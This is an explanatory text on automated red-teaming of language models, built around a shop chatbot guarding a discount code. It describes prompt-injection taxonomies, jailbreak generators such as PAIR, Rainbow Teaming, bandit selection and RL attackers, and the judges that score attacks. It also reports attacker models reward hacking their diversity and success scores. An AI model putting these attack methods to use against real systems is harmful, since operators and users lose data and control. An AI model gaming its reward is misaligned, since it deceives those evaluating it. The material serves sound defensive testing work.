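| Attribute it to a source | Structural spoofing | 5: delimiters, control tokens, disguise as structured data, invented dialogue, fake tool results | The message looks like a notice from the shop's own system |
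| Recognize an instruction and rank it against others | Instruction manipulation | 7: plain command, override, embedding in another task, emphasis, indirect phrasing, execution rules, proxy request | A question about delivery rules includes the request as one step |
| Weigh the reasons to comply | Social engineering | 7: authority, emotion, urgency or threat, pretext, commitment, social proof, argument or obligation | The writer claims to work for the shop |
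| Judge the request in its situation | Scenario framing | 4: persona, simulation, fiction, game | The chatbot is to play a character who gives codes away |
| Choose the form of the reply | Output coercion | 3: dictated opening, ban on refusing, forced format | The message allows only a one-word answer |

The 34 techniques divide into 131 sub-techniques, which are recognizable forms that a technique takes in real attacks. A false error message, for example, is one form of fake tool result. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a later snapshot of PIAtlas, which has 132 sub-techniques, to guide an automated attacker. A library that stores PIAtlas labels should therefore also store the version.

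To count as a technique, a construction must be visible in the text, change the part its class covers without changing the request or the delivery, act on the model instead of a human reader, and not duplicate another technique in the class.

Written rules are used to categorize patterns that could fit more than one category. An attacker who claims a role in ordinary prose, such as being a manager, is using social engineering. Formatting the message to look like a manager's system notice is structural spoofing, and giving the chatbot a role is scenario framing. Writing a message in French is obfuscation, but asking the chatbot to translate the payload is instruction manipulation. Text that a web page hides from human readers but passes to the model unchanged counts as delivery, while invisible characters that reach the model count as obfuscation.

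Annotators apply the tests in a fixed order. They decode any hidden text first, since the other tests need readable words, and check for instruction manipulation last.

In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis divide an attack into six decisions because an attacker can change each one while leaving the other five alone. They acknowledge that other counts are possible and that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense. They also cite research on models' internal workings that supports parts of the scheme. One study found that models represent injected text in a user's style as the user's own words, even inside tags that mark it as a tool's output, and that this confusion predicts whether the attack succeeds. Another found that models encode refusal separately from the harmfulness of a request, which fits the idea that an attacker can target the form of the reply by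 itself. These findings make individual decisions more plausible but do not show that there are exactly six.

### How well the classes fit real attacks

Damianakis and Psounis tested whether PIAtlas can describe real attacks by having a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, label 8,663 templates from PICorpus. Thirteen benchmarks supplied 4,663 of the templates, and the other 4,000 were a sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant that had live defences. The model labelled every technique it found in each template and quoted the words that justified each label. More than 99.5% of the quotations occur word for word in the templates.

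The first author then labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers. The comparison uses the micro-F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that the author also gave with the share of the author's labels that the model found. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, but its full set of techniques matched the author's for only 56% of the templates. The shop could rely on such a model to sort a library into six classes, but a person should check any technique label that matters.

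The only human judge in this comparison also helped design the taxonomy. The comparison shows that the model applies the rules much as their author does, but it is still unknown whether an outsider with the same rulebook would agree.

In a separate test, the researchers grouped the benchmark templates without using the PIAtlas labels. They used an encoder, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers, to represent each template by its rhetorical strategy instead of its topic, and an algorithm then sorted the templates into 33 clusters. They measured how well the clusters matched the labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The clusters scored 0.51, compared with 0.40 for grouping the templates by the benchmark they came from. Without ASB's 2,000 near-copies, the scores fell to 0.37 and 0.32.

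Overall, templates that used the same techniques were modestly more likely to share a cluster, but this advantage came entirely from pairs within the same benchmark. Among those pairs, 47.8% of the ones with the same techniques shared a cluster, compared with 9.3% of the others. Across benchmarks, only 0.2% of pairs with the same techniques shared a cluster, below the 4.8% for random pairs. The encoder's clusters reflected each benchmark's writing style more than techniques shared across benchmarks.

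In the broadest test of PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis compared its six classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. They matched 779 categories to at least one class and assigned the other 709 to different axes, such as goal or delivery. No category required a seventh class, but some matches were loose. For example, attacks in HiddenLayer's category "cognitive manipulation" fall into five of the six classes, depending on the technique they use.

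The absence of a seventh class is weaker evidence than it seems that the six classes are complete. Every injection contains some instruction, and the rules assign a text to instruction manipulation if it passes no other test, so every injection fits somewhere. If attackers discovered a seventh mechanism, it might be labelled as a plain command, and someone would have to notice that these commands worked surprisingly well to identify it.

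Damianakis and Psounis treat the six classes as a heuristic that further evidence could overturn. They would add a class only if it worked through a mechanism the others lack, could not be described as a technique of an existing class, appeared in at least three independent sources or incidents, and needed a different kind of defence. They would merge two classes if models turned out to read both parts in a single decision. PIAtlas does not predict which technique will work on a particular model, but it is already good enough for its best uses, as a shared vocabulary and a checklist.

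### What other classifications are good for

In Jailbreak Foundry, Fang and colleagues classify attack programs instead of texts and give each one two labels, one of which describes its search strategy. A single-pass program writes one input. A sampling program writes many independent variants and keeps one that works. A stateful program changes its approach based on its own history, without using the target's replies. A program with the victim in the loop revises its input based on the target's replies.

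The other label describes the carrier, which is the packaging around the harmful request. The carrier can be a rewording, a surrounding scenario, a formal structure such as code or an equation, a disguise that the model has to undo, or a mixture of strategies.

Four search strategies and five carriers make 20 combinations, and the 30 attacks use only 12 of them. All three attacks that use a formal structure are single-pass, so a developer could try one that revises the equation after each refusal. The gap may reflect which papers the researchers selected, but developers can still get ideas from the unused combinations. The labels also help to compare targets. Formal structures succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 65.2% of tests on average and disguises in 26.0%, although the first figure is based on only those three attacks.

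The two systems complement each other. PIAtlas cannot record how somebody found a text, and Jailbreak Foundry's "mixture" label does not identify the mixture's contents. PIAtlas covers injections, while Jailbreak Foundry covers jailbreaks. A team building a generator would want search labels to choose between programs and PIAtlas labels to sort the texts those programs produce.

Standards bodies and industry groups classify attacks for other purposes. Damianakis and Psounis write that the 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and capabilities. This suits the planning stage, when a team writes its threat model. In the shop example, the team would list a privacy compromise by someone who can only send queries. To cover attacks through product reviews, it would add an attacker who controls one of the chatbot's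 resources.

OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection is more useful for finding where an attack could enter a chatbot. It describes an attack by the surface that delivers it, how it spreads and how its text is encoded. A developer can check which of these surfaces the shop's chatbot has (direct input, retrieved documents, tool output, connections to tools and stored memory).

MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, maintains ATLAS, which groups attack techniques by the tactics they serve and includes case studies of real attacks. Security teams can use its shared terms to report an incident from start to finish. If somebody stole the shop's code through a review and then placed fraudulent orders, a team could describe more of that sequence with ATLAS than with a taxonomy of wording.

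MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, sorts single-message jailbreaks by how they manipulate the model. This makes its scheme the closest of the four to PIAtlas, but it includes some automated search methods among its categories and does not cover attacks on agents.

None of these four would be enough to organize the shop's library. NIST and OWASP, for instance, have no category for structural spoofing, so a team could follow either one and never test a message that imitates the system's own format.

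Practitioners also build classifications, such as the Arcanum taxonomy for auditors and penetration testers, which has separate branches for the attacker's intents, techniques, ways to evade filters and points of entry. According to Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1*, the taxonomy grew from 107 to 172 nodes in the latest version, and every node now has a code that reports can cite. Such codes are useful in any library because old test results stay understandable even if someone later renames a technique.

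### Combining techniques

Real attacks often use several techniques at once, so PIAtlas labels pieces of a text and gives the whole text all of their labels. The shop's staff message has two labels, one for an authority claim and one for a plain command. If the writer adds that a customer is waiting and demands a one-word answer, the message has four labels from three classes.

The number of combinations grows quickly. If order does not matter, 34 techniques give

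34 × 33 / 2 = 561 pairs and 34 × 33 × 32 / 6 = 5,984 triples.

Suppose the shop tests every triple of techniques 20 times with a single goal. That makes 119,680 attempts, which would take almost 14 days if they ran one after another at ten seconds each. Testing each technique separately would take 680 attempts and less than two hours.

Some of these combinations are not worth running. A plain command is the default way to make any request, so the 33 pairs that contain it add little to the other technique. Other combinations can garble the message, as transformations do when they are applied in the wrong order.

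Testers can use existing attacks to decide which combinations to try first. In the benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, the median template uses two classes and three techniques. About 77% of the templates use only one or two classes, and none uses more than five. The researchers conclude that attacks usually combine a few mechanisms from a small set. The most common pairs of classes all include instruction manipulation, which is unsurprising because nearly every template contains a command. The most common pair without it is social engineering with scenario framing, which appears in 482 templates.

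In their figures for the LLMail-Inject competition, by contrast, only about 23% of templates use one or two classes, and the rest combine at least three. People who had to get past live defences apparently combined more mechanisms than people who wrote benchmarks. The sample over-represents messages that got the assistant to act, which may exaggerate the difference, but the shop should probably still go beyond pairs when testing a defended chatbot.

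Combining techniques makes it harder to tell why an attack worked. If a message obtains the discount code using a claim to be staff, time pressure and a forced format, any one of them may have been enough. The team can find out by testing all eight versions, from the bare request to the full message, with enough repeats of each. This also keeps the library small, because an entry with one effective technique is easier to reuse than one that also includes two ineffective ones.

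A library of automatically generated attacks needs separate fields for the technique requested and the techniques found in the finished text, since an attack filed only under the requested technique may test a different one. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis ask a language model to write each injection with a single sub-technique and leave deliberate combinations for later work. The model sometimes uses a different technique or adds others, so they label the finished text without regard to the request.

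## How do generators produce new inputs instead of replaying stored ones?

A saved regression test can only show whether an old weakness has come back, and stored attacks can fail when the model changes. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) took attacks found on each of several models and tried them on the others. Of the attacks found on Llama 2, 64% worked on Mistral 7B, but only 1% of those found on Mistral worked on Llama 2. If the shop switched to another model, almost all its stored attacks might fail, even if the new model had weaknesses of its own.

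To find those weaknesses, a generator has to write new inputs. The main methods differ in how much they use the target's replies, and the table lists them from least to most adaptive.

| Method | What it stores | Feedback it needs | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling templates | Patterns, goals, transformations | None | One call to the target per input | Keeps sending patterns the target resists |
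| Mutation and selection | A pool of the best inputs so far | A score for each reply | Thousands of calls | The pool fills with near-copies |
| Rewriting by an attacker model | Earlier tries at the current goal | The text of each reply | About three model calls per try | Pursues a poor idea and starts afresh with each goal |
| Archive | The best input in each category | A comparison of two replies | Several model calls per candidate | Inputs that differ only in their labels |
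| Learned choice | A library and a small prediction model | Success or failure | Thousands of trials | Concentrates on the easiest goals |
| Reinforcement learning | Changed weights in the attacker model | A numerical reward | Training a large model | Repeats one attack or games the reward |

### Filling templates at random

The simplest generator combines stored templates, payloads and transformations. It needs no feedback, so it can prepare every message before sending the first. It also uses few tokens. When Wang and colleagues attacked GPT-5.2, several simple methods used fewer than 200,000 tokens each, while the adaptive method that used the most needed 9.44 million. The simple generator's weakness is that it doesn't adjust later messages when the chatbot refuses earlier ones.

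A library can also become too large to test exhaustively. WildTeaming (2024) draws on more than 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics from the internet. It picks a request and some tactics at random and has an attacker model combine them in a message. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* that there are more than 8 trillion ways to combine one request with two tactics. Random selection samples this space widely, but it ignores earlier results, so a tactic that has repeatedly failed is as likely to be chosen as one that has just worked.

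### Mutation and selection

A generator can use its results by keeping the inputs that come closest to success and changing them. Software testers have long used a similar method, called fuzzing, to make programs crash. For the shop it would work like this:

1. Start with a pool of, say, 20 messages from the library.
2. Pick one and change it, for example by replacing words, adding a sentence or joining it to part of another message.
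3. Send the new message and score the reply.
4. If the new message scores higher than the worst one in the pool, put it in that one's place. Return to step 2.

The score has to distinguish between failures. If the shop's judge only searches for MAPLE20, every unsuccessful message scores zero and the program has no basis for choosing which ones to keep. A graded judge could give 1 for a flat refusal, 3 for a reply that confirms there is a code and 5 for the code itself. The program could then build on a message that scored 3.

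This method can require thousands of calls. In the GPT-5.2 test by Wang and colleagues, GPTFuzzer, which mutates jailbreak templates, made 9,705 calls and succeeded on 11% of the requests. AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm (a search that also recombines its best candidates), made 9,406 calls and succeeded on 2%. GPTFuzzer succeeded far more often against some other recent models, including on 97% of requests to DeepSeek-R1, so its high number of calls on GPT-5.2 was due to the target as well as the method.

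Selection also reduces variety. Suppose one role-play message in a pool of 20 scores 4 and the others score 2 or less. Most variants of the role-play will score 3 or 4, so after a few rounds they will have replaced the other messages, leaving the shop with 20 versions of one attack.

### An attacker model that reads the replies

Scores leave out useful details in the chatbot's reply, such as a remark that it discusses codes only with staff. A language model can read the reply and use those details. PAIR, a method from 2023, gives an attacker model the goal, its last message, the target's reply and the judge's score, and asks for a better message. A related method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, has the attacker write several revisions at each step and develops only the most promising ones, so the search depends less on the first idea being good.

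In single-turn versions, each revision opens a new chat. The attacker model can see its earlier failures, but the chatbot can't, so they don't make it more likely to refuse. In a multi-turn conversation, the chatbot reads the whole exchange each time it answers. An attacker can build on what the chatbot has already said, for instance by discussing late deliveries, then discounts in general, and only then the code. But an earlier refusal stays in the conversation too, and may make the next one more likely.

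Each try takes about three calls, one each to the attacker, the target and the judge. In a conversation, the calls also get longer because each one includes the earlier messages. In the GPT-5.2 test, the multi-turn method Crescendo made only 1,161 calls but used 6.11 million tokens, or about 5,300 per call, compared with 970 for GPTFuzzer.

PAIR does not reuse tactics across goals. If claiming to be staff gets the chatbot to reveal a discount code, PAIR has to find that tactic again when the goal changes to a customer's address. AutoDAN-Turbo, a later method, stores successful tactics for reuse, but according to Zymet and colleagues, it found only a few dozen new ones over many trials.

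It is harder to say how varied such attacks are. Wang and colleagues turned each successful message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between the embeddings. PAIR had one of the highest scores, 0.787, where 0 would mean identical messages. But the messages covered many different harmful requests, and two messages on different subjects can be far apart even if they use the same technique. The high score therefore doesn't prove that PAIR found many different techniques.

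### Keeping the best input in each category

Samvelyan and colleagues designed Rainbow Teaming to keep many kinds of attack as it searches. It adapts MAP-Elites, a 2015 evolutionary algorithm that sorts candidates into the cells of a grid, called an archive, and keeps the best candidate in each cell.

The shop could use a grid of three goals and four styles. The invented scores below measure how badly the chatbot failed on each cell's message, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a complete failure.

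| Goal | Staff claim | Role-play | Short story | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the discount code | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reveal another customer's address | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Promise a refund against the rules | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

One round of the search has six steps.

1. The program picks a parent at random from the 12 messages, here the staff claim that asks for the code.
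2. It picks a cell for the new message and favours cells with low scores. If it weighted each cell by one minus its score, the story about an address would have a 14% chance and the staff claim about the code only 1.4%. Suppose it picks the story about an address.
3. A language model, the mutator, changes the parent once for each side of the grid. It first replaces the request for the code with a request for an address, then turns the message into a short story.
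4. The program compares the new message with its parent and discards it if the wording is too similar.
5. It sends the message to the chatbot, which names the town where another customer lives.
6. A judge model compares this reply with the one that the cell's current message produced, which was a flat refusal. The new reply is worse for the shop, so the new message takes over the cell.

A later message for this cell would replace this one if it obtained the full address. If it obtained only the customer's first name, the judge would probably prefer the current message and the program would discard the new one. The judge compares the two replies several times, in both orders, and the majority decides. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer comparisons to scores because language models agree with people more often when they compare two replies. A fixed scale also has a maximum, and once a message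 reaches it, a better one can't score higher.

A new message can replace only the current message in its own cell, so no single style can fill all 12 cells. In an ordinary pool of 12, variants of the successful staff claim could fill every place. The grid limits staff claims to three cells, however well they work, and reserves the other nine for role-plays, stories and French. A story that scores 0.2 stays in the grid unless a better story with the same goal replaces it.

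Weak cells also benefit from strong ones, because a message that works for one goal may need only small changes to work for another. In the experiments, success fell when the program wrote each message from scratch or changed messages only within their own cells. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes a later version of the method and includes pseudocode.

Samvelyan and colleagues combined ten risk categories with ten styles, giving an archive of 100 cells with one message each. After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2 and Llama 3, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the archived messages produced unsafe replies. This rate counts only the winning message in each cell, after an average of 20 rounds per cell, so it is not comparable with a rate that counts every attempt.

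The grid can still fill with similar messages, however, because the program records the style it asked for and does not check which style the mutator used. A message can also fit two styles at once, such as a story in which the chatbot plays a character. When the researchers turned off the similarity check in step 4, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of repeated wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search copied its most effective messages into many cells. When it was on, the check discarded about 24% of new messages. The shop's team should therefore read the 12 messages before reporting that it has found 12 different weaknesses.

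Specific harmful content was harder to elicit. The researchers generated 1,000 messages for the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench and counted a message as successful if any of four replies was harmful. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, found 66 successes, but JailbreakBench's own classifier found 8. PAIR, using the same model to write its messages, had fewer successes than Rainbow Teaming under both classifiers, with 14 and 1 respectively.

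In more recent tests by Wang and colleagues, its success rate ranged from 0.5% against GPT-5.2 to 96.5% against Hunyuan-A13B. They also report almost no diversity among its successful messages against GPT-5.2, but so few messages succeeded that there was hardly anything to compare.

### Setting requirements for the whole collection

A generator can also aim for variety by setting a minimum for the whole collection. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treat testing as a search for a set *A* of prompts that maximizes

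Σ*ₚ* Σ*ⱼ* *wⱼ* *Vⱼ*(*p*, *M*(*p*)).

Here *p* is a prompt in the set and *M*(*p*) is the target's reply. *Vⱼ* is a score from 0 to 1 for how clearly the reply shows a failure of type *j*, and *wⱼ* is the importance of that type. The six types are leaking private data, misusing tools, deceptive behaviour, deliberate underperformance, gaming a stated scoring rule and giving misleading reasoning.

A thousand copies of one successful prompt would score highly on this sum alone, so Wei and colleagues add three constraints. The set may contain at most 1,000 prompts, its diversity must be at least 0.7, and at least 80% of the failure types must occur, which means at least five of the six.

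The search starts from a selection of known attacks and uses a language model to write new prompts for each type of failure. It then mutates these prompts by replacing words, changing sentence structure, altering the context or strengthening the attack. It keeps prompts that score higher or add something new, and drops redundant ones.

Wei and colleagues tested mainly on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model. They gave their system and four alternatives the same query budget and counted the distinct failures that reviewers confirmed.

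| Method | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 |
| Three human experts | 12 |
| Known templates | 18 |
| AdvPrompter, an automated attacker | 23 |
| Wei and colleagues' system | 47 |

Of the 47 failures, 21 were severe and 12 were new compared with the starting prompts and public benchmarks. The researchers estimate the cost at $12.50 per failure.

They also removed the constraints one at a time. Without the diversity requirement, the system found 39 failures, only 6 of them new. Without the coverage requirement, it found 44, but they belonged to just two of the six types. The total alone would barely show this loss of coverage. Doubling the limit to 2,000 prompts added two failures, and removing it added five. The reported efficiency without a limit was 1.1 failures per hundred prompts, which implies that those five required about 3,700 extra prompts.

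The lead over AdvPrompter is large, but the evidence for broader coverage is weaker because AdvPrompter and the templates also found failures of all six types. The experts' total of 12 is a poor measure of human skill, since an equal number of queries favours a program that can write prompts endlessly over people who think about each one. The definition of a failure is also broad. In one case, the model invented realistic personal details, and this counted as a leak even though the details might not belong to anyone. The researchers acknowledge that they need to test more models and that the automatic scores still require expert review.

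### Learning which library entries to combine

Mutation and archives change the messages. Zymet and colleagues at the bank Capital One instead improved the choice of requests and tactics used to build them. Their system, Adaptive Instruction Composition, takes both from WildTeaming and learns which combinations are likely to work.

It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler with many machines has to decide between playing the one that has paid best so far and trying others that might pay more. With trillions of combinations, the system could never try each one, so it has to apply what it learns from one combination to similar ones. A round goes as follows:

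1. The system draws 500 random combinations, each with one request and one tactic.
2. It turns every text into an embedding and compresses the embedding to ten numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A small neural network with 2,201 weights estimates how likely each combination is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is.
4. For each combination, the system draws a random score from a bell curve centred on the estimate. The curve is wider if the estimate is more uncertain.
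5. It passes the combination with the highest score to the attacker model, which writes the message.
6. The target replies, a judge decides whether the attack worked, and the network adjusts its weights. If the attack worked, the system never uses that exact combination again.

The random draw in step 4, known as Thompson sampling, gives uncertain combinations a chance of being chosen. Suppose a staff claim has an estimate of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a rarely used story has an estimate of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The system would choose the story over the staff claim about a quarter of the time. If the story kept failing, its estimate and uncertainty would both shrink, and the system would choose it less often.

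A setting called λ controls how wide the curves are. Zymet and colleagues tested a cautious version, which explores more, and an aggressive one, which concentrates sooner on what works. They ran 10,000 trials with each version and with WildTeaming's random choice, using Mixtral-8x7B as the attacker and Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

| Target | Random choice | Cautious bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
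| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive version had five times as many successes as random choice (4,500 vs. 876), but they involved only 1.2 times as many different requests (1,052 vs. 864). Its successful messages were also more alike. The cautious version had 1,552 successes with 1,321 different requests, and its messages were about as varied as those from random choice. The cautious version is probably better for mapping a chatbot's weaknesses, and the aggressive version for collecting many examples of a known weakness.

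Using three tactics per message instead of one increased variety. Against Mistral-7B, the aggressive version succeeded with 3,663 different requests, up from 2,613, although its total successes fell slightly.

The trained network was also useful against other models. An aggressive bandit trained on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25.4% of trials against Llama-3-70B without further training, nearly three times the rate of random choice. A team could therefore train on its own small model before testing one that is slow or expensive to query.

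On HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful behaviours, the system succeeded on 100% of behaviours against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. The best earlier method in the comparison, AutoDAN-Turbo, scored 97.6% and 67.2%. A behaviour counted as broken if any of up to 150 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 1.8% chance per attempt would be enough to reach 93.4%. Zymet and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from an earlier paper instead of running all the methods side by side.

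They acknowledge that they tested only three models, all with open weights, and that Llama Guard 2 may have misjudged some replies. A run took 10 to 12 hours and 70 to 120 GPU hours, about as long as WildTeaming. The attacker can phrase a message in new ways, but the system chooses only among tactics already in the library, so it may never find the trick that works on the shop's chatbot if nobody has recorded it.

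### Why rewarding success alone makes attacks repetitive

With reinforcement learning, the attacker model writes attacks and receives a reward for each, and a training program adjusts the model's weights so that highly rewarded attacks become more likely. OpenAI trains GPT-Red this way through self-play, in which the attacker and its target train against each other.

The simplest reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose stories succeed against the shop's chatbot 60% of the time and role-plays 50%. An attacker that uses both equally averages a reward of 0.55, while one that writes only stories averages 0.60. Training therefore pushes the attacker to abandon role-play, even though role-play would reveal a second weakness in the chatbot.

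A common training method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), works towards this step by step. The attacker writes a group of messages for one goal, and each message's reward *r* becomes an advantage,

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

If 4 of 16 messages succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the successful messages more likely and the others less likely. The formula has no reward for being different, so if three of the four successes were stories, the next group will probably contain more stories, which then supply even more of the successes.

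Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how training changed an attacker's success rate and the variety of its messages. In three runs, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters learned to attack the smaller Phi-4-mini, which was learning to refuse at the same time. Tava tested the attacker on 26 goals against the original Phi-4-mini. At the start, the attacker's first message succeeded for at most 4% of the goals. After 24 updates, it succeeded for 58% to 85%. Meanwhile, the average distance between messages with the same goal fell by 37% to 39%.

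Early in training, 14% of the successful attacks presented the request as a story or hypothetical case, and by the end 63% did. At the last update, this style made up 79% of successes in one run but 32% in another, where three other styles were still common. A program assigned the style labels and no person checked them. The messages also grew longer, and longer messages tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared messages of similar length, the loss was smaller, at 28% to 32%.

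Training the target alongside the attacker delays the narrowing. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports that an attacker facing an unchanging target lost half its variety in 12 updates, compared with 11% for an attacker whose target was also learning. The shop's chatbot stays the same during a test, so its test is exposed to the faster narrowing. Attacks that closely resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so repetition was consistently rewarded. Each condition had only one run, and Tava did not test a different reward, so the results suggest but do not prove that the success-only reward caused the narrowing.

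### Rewarding variety

According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), automated attackers tend to either repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed both extremes against GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker model given one example and no training produced varied attacks but succeeded only 1% of the time. One trained only to succeed reached 96%, but its attacks were nearly identical.

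A language model first wrote thousands of specific goals, separately from the attacks, each with a yes-or-no question for checking the reply. For the shop, a goal might be to obtain a customer's address, and the question would be "Does this reply contain a customer's address?" The attacker also received an example attack for each goal and a reward for staying fairly close to that example. Because the examples differed, this reward discouraged the attacker from using the same message for every goal.

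The attacks still resembled each other in style, so the researchers had the attacker write five in a row for each goal and rewarded it for making each one different from those before. For the attack at step *T*, the diversity reward is

*R*_div = 1 − max *sim*(*style*(*p_t*), *style*(*p_T*)),

where *sim* measures similarity and the maximum covers all earlier attacks *p_t* in the sequence. An attack thus scores poorly if it closely resembles even one earlier attack. To calculate *style*, the program takes the attack's embedding and removes the part that represents the goal. Without this step, the attacker could earn the reward by changing the subject and keeping the trick.

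Finally, the program multiplies the rewards. If it added them, an exact repeat with a success score of 1 and a diversity score of 0 would get the same total as an attack that scored 0.5 on both. Multiplying gives the repeat 0 and the other attack 0.25.

Beutel and colleagues' full method succeeded in 79% of jailbreak attempts and had a style diversity of 0.48, compared with 0.05 for an attacker trained only to succeed and 0.67 for the untrained attacker. It recovered much of the lost variety but succeeded moderately less often than the attacker trained only to succeed. For indirect prompt injections, it succeeded 35% of the time, with a style diversity of 0.62. Results varied considerably between training runs.

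### How attackers game the reward

An attacker in training can learn to earn reward without finding weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text to its messages, which moved the embeddings apart without changing the underlying attack. They then penalized long messages.

The jailbreak experiments had a second problem that was harder to solve. Half of the attacker's success reward came from a general safety classifier and half from the question about its specific goal, and the attacker mostly learned to satisfy the classifier. The full method succeeded 79% of the time when judged by the classifier, but only about 3% when judged by the specific questions. In the shop example, an attacker told to obtain an address would have learned to make the chatbot say something offensive instead.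 The indirect injections did not have this problem because the specific question was their only measure of success.

Diversity scores can also mislead researchers. Beutel and colleagues tested an earlier method that rewards an attacker for producing attacks that differ from its previous batches. The attacks scored as varied, but human readers found them fairly uniform.

The choice of judge also matters. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), attackers trained on a single goal with one garak detector as the reward wrote simpler attacks and gamed the reward more often. The researchers found little gaming when they used detailed instructions and a range of language-model judges. In that setup, the more successful attackers also tended to produce more varied attacks. An extra reward for diversity helped in some runs but caused others to collapse, producing very poor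 attackers.

The shop's simple search for MAPLE20 has a similar loophole. An attacker whose instructions include the code could learn to write "Is MAPLE20 still valid?" and earn a reward whenever the chatbot repeats the code, even in a refusal. The team can prevent this by keeping the code out of the attacker's instructions and changing it for each training run, so that the attacker cannot reuse a memorized one.

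The loopholes in a judge based on a language model are less obvious. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) calls dependence on such imperfect judges a fundamental challenge for this kind of training. The study used one judge for training and another for the final test, and compared the automatic verdicts with human ones. An attacker that has learned to exploit one judge's mistakes is less likely to fool a second judge, unless both make the same mistakes.

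## How does a tool decide that an attack worked, and what does its score mean?

Judges make mistakes even when no attacker is training against them. Suppose the shop's chatbot gives away the secret code MAPLE20 by replying "maple twenty". A search for MAPLE20 finds nothing, so the tool records a failed attack although the customer now has the code. This is a false negative. If the chatbot instead makes up a code and replies "Your code is SPRING15", a language model that judges the reply without knowing the real code may count it as a leak, which is a false positive. A reported success rate contains both kinds of error, in proportions that depend on the judge.

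### Five kinds of judge

| Judge | Method in the shop's test | Successes it can miss | Possible false alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String match | Searches the reply for MAPLE20 | The code in words, backwards or encoded | A refusal that repeats a customer's correct guess | Almost none |
| Trained classifier | Compares the reply with patterns learned from labelled examples | Leaks unlike those in its training data | Harmless replies that resemble leaks | Collecting the labels |
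| Language-model judge | Reads the request and the reply, then answers a question about them | A leak that follows a refusal | An invented code | At least one model call per reply |
| State check | Looks in the order system for discounts on orders that arrived on time | A leaked code that nobody has used yet | A discount that an employee applied during the test | A test copy of the shop's systems |
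| Human review | A person reads the reply | Leaks that a tired reader overlooks | A reader's stricter view of what counts as a leak | Staff time |

String matching suits a goal with one right answer, such as MAPLE20. It is much weaker for open-ended requests, where no single string marks a success. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), early jailbreak studies often counted an attack as successful if the reply did not begin with a stock refusal phrase. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) shows how this fails. A model that was supposed to write an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent warned parents about the danger instead. The warning counted as a successful attack because it contained no stock refusal phrase.

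Other studies reused classifiers that detect toxic language. Mu points out that a reply can be toxic without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can be polite. A toxicity classifier would miss every leak of the shop's code, because the code is seven harmless characters. HarmBench's classifier avoids this problem because its input includes a description of the forbidden behaviour as well as the reply.

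A language-model judge can check whether an attack met almost any goal that a tester can describe. In the simplest version, the judge answers one yes-or-no question about the whole reply, and an agreeable tone can mislead it. In an example from Davis and colleagues, the judge counted an attack as successful after a chatbot was asked about secretly mining cryptocurrency on hijacked devices. The reply began with "Certainly" but then explained how to investigate a break-in to one's own wallet.

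Several newer judges divide the decision into smaller ones. StrongREJECT first checks whether the reply is a refusal, and then rates how specific and convincing it is. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. Davis and colleagues turn the question around:

1. A language model sees only the reply and writes the request that its content would answer. It ignores anything the reply merely repeats or refuses. If no content remains, the attack has failed.
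2. The model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
3. For each decoy, a fresh query compares the decoy and the reconstructed request with the original. It picks the one that asks for the same thing, or neither.
4. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction wins most of the five comparisons.

This method should reject the advice about the wallet, but it would probably accept SPRING15, because the reply does supply a discount code. Only a judge that is given the real code can detect that SPRING15 is made up. The shop could put MAPLE20 in the judge's instructions and also run the string match.

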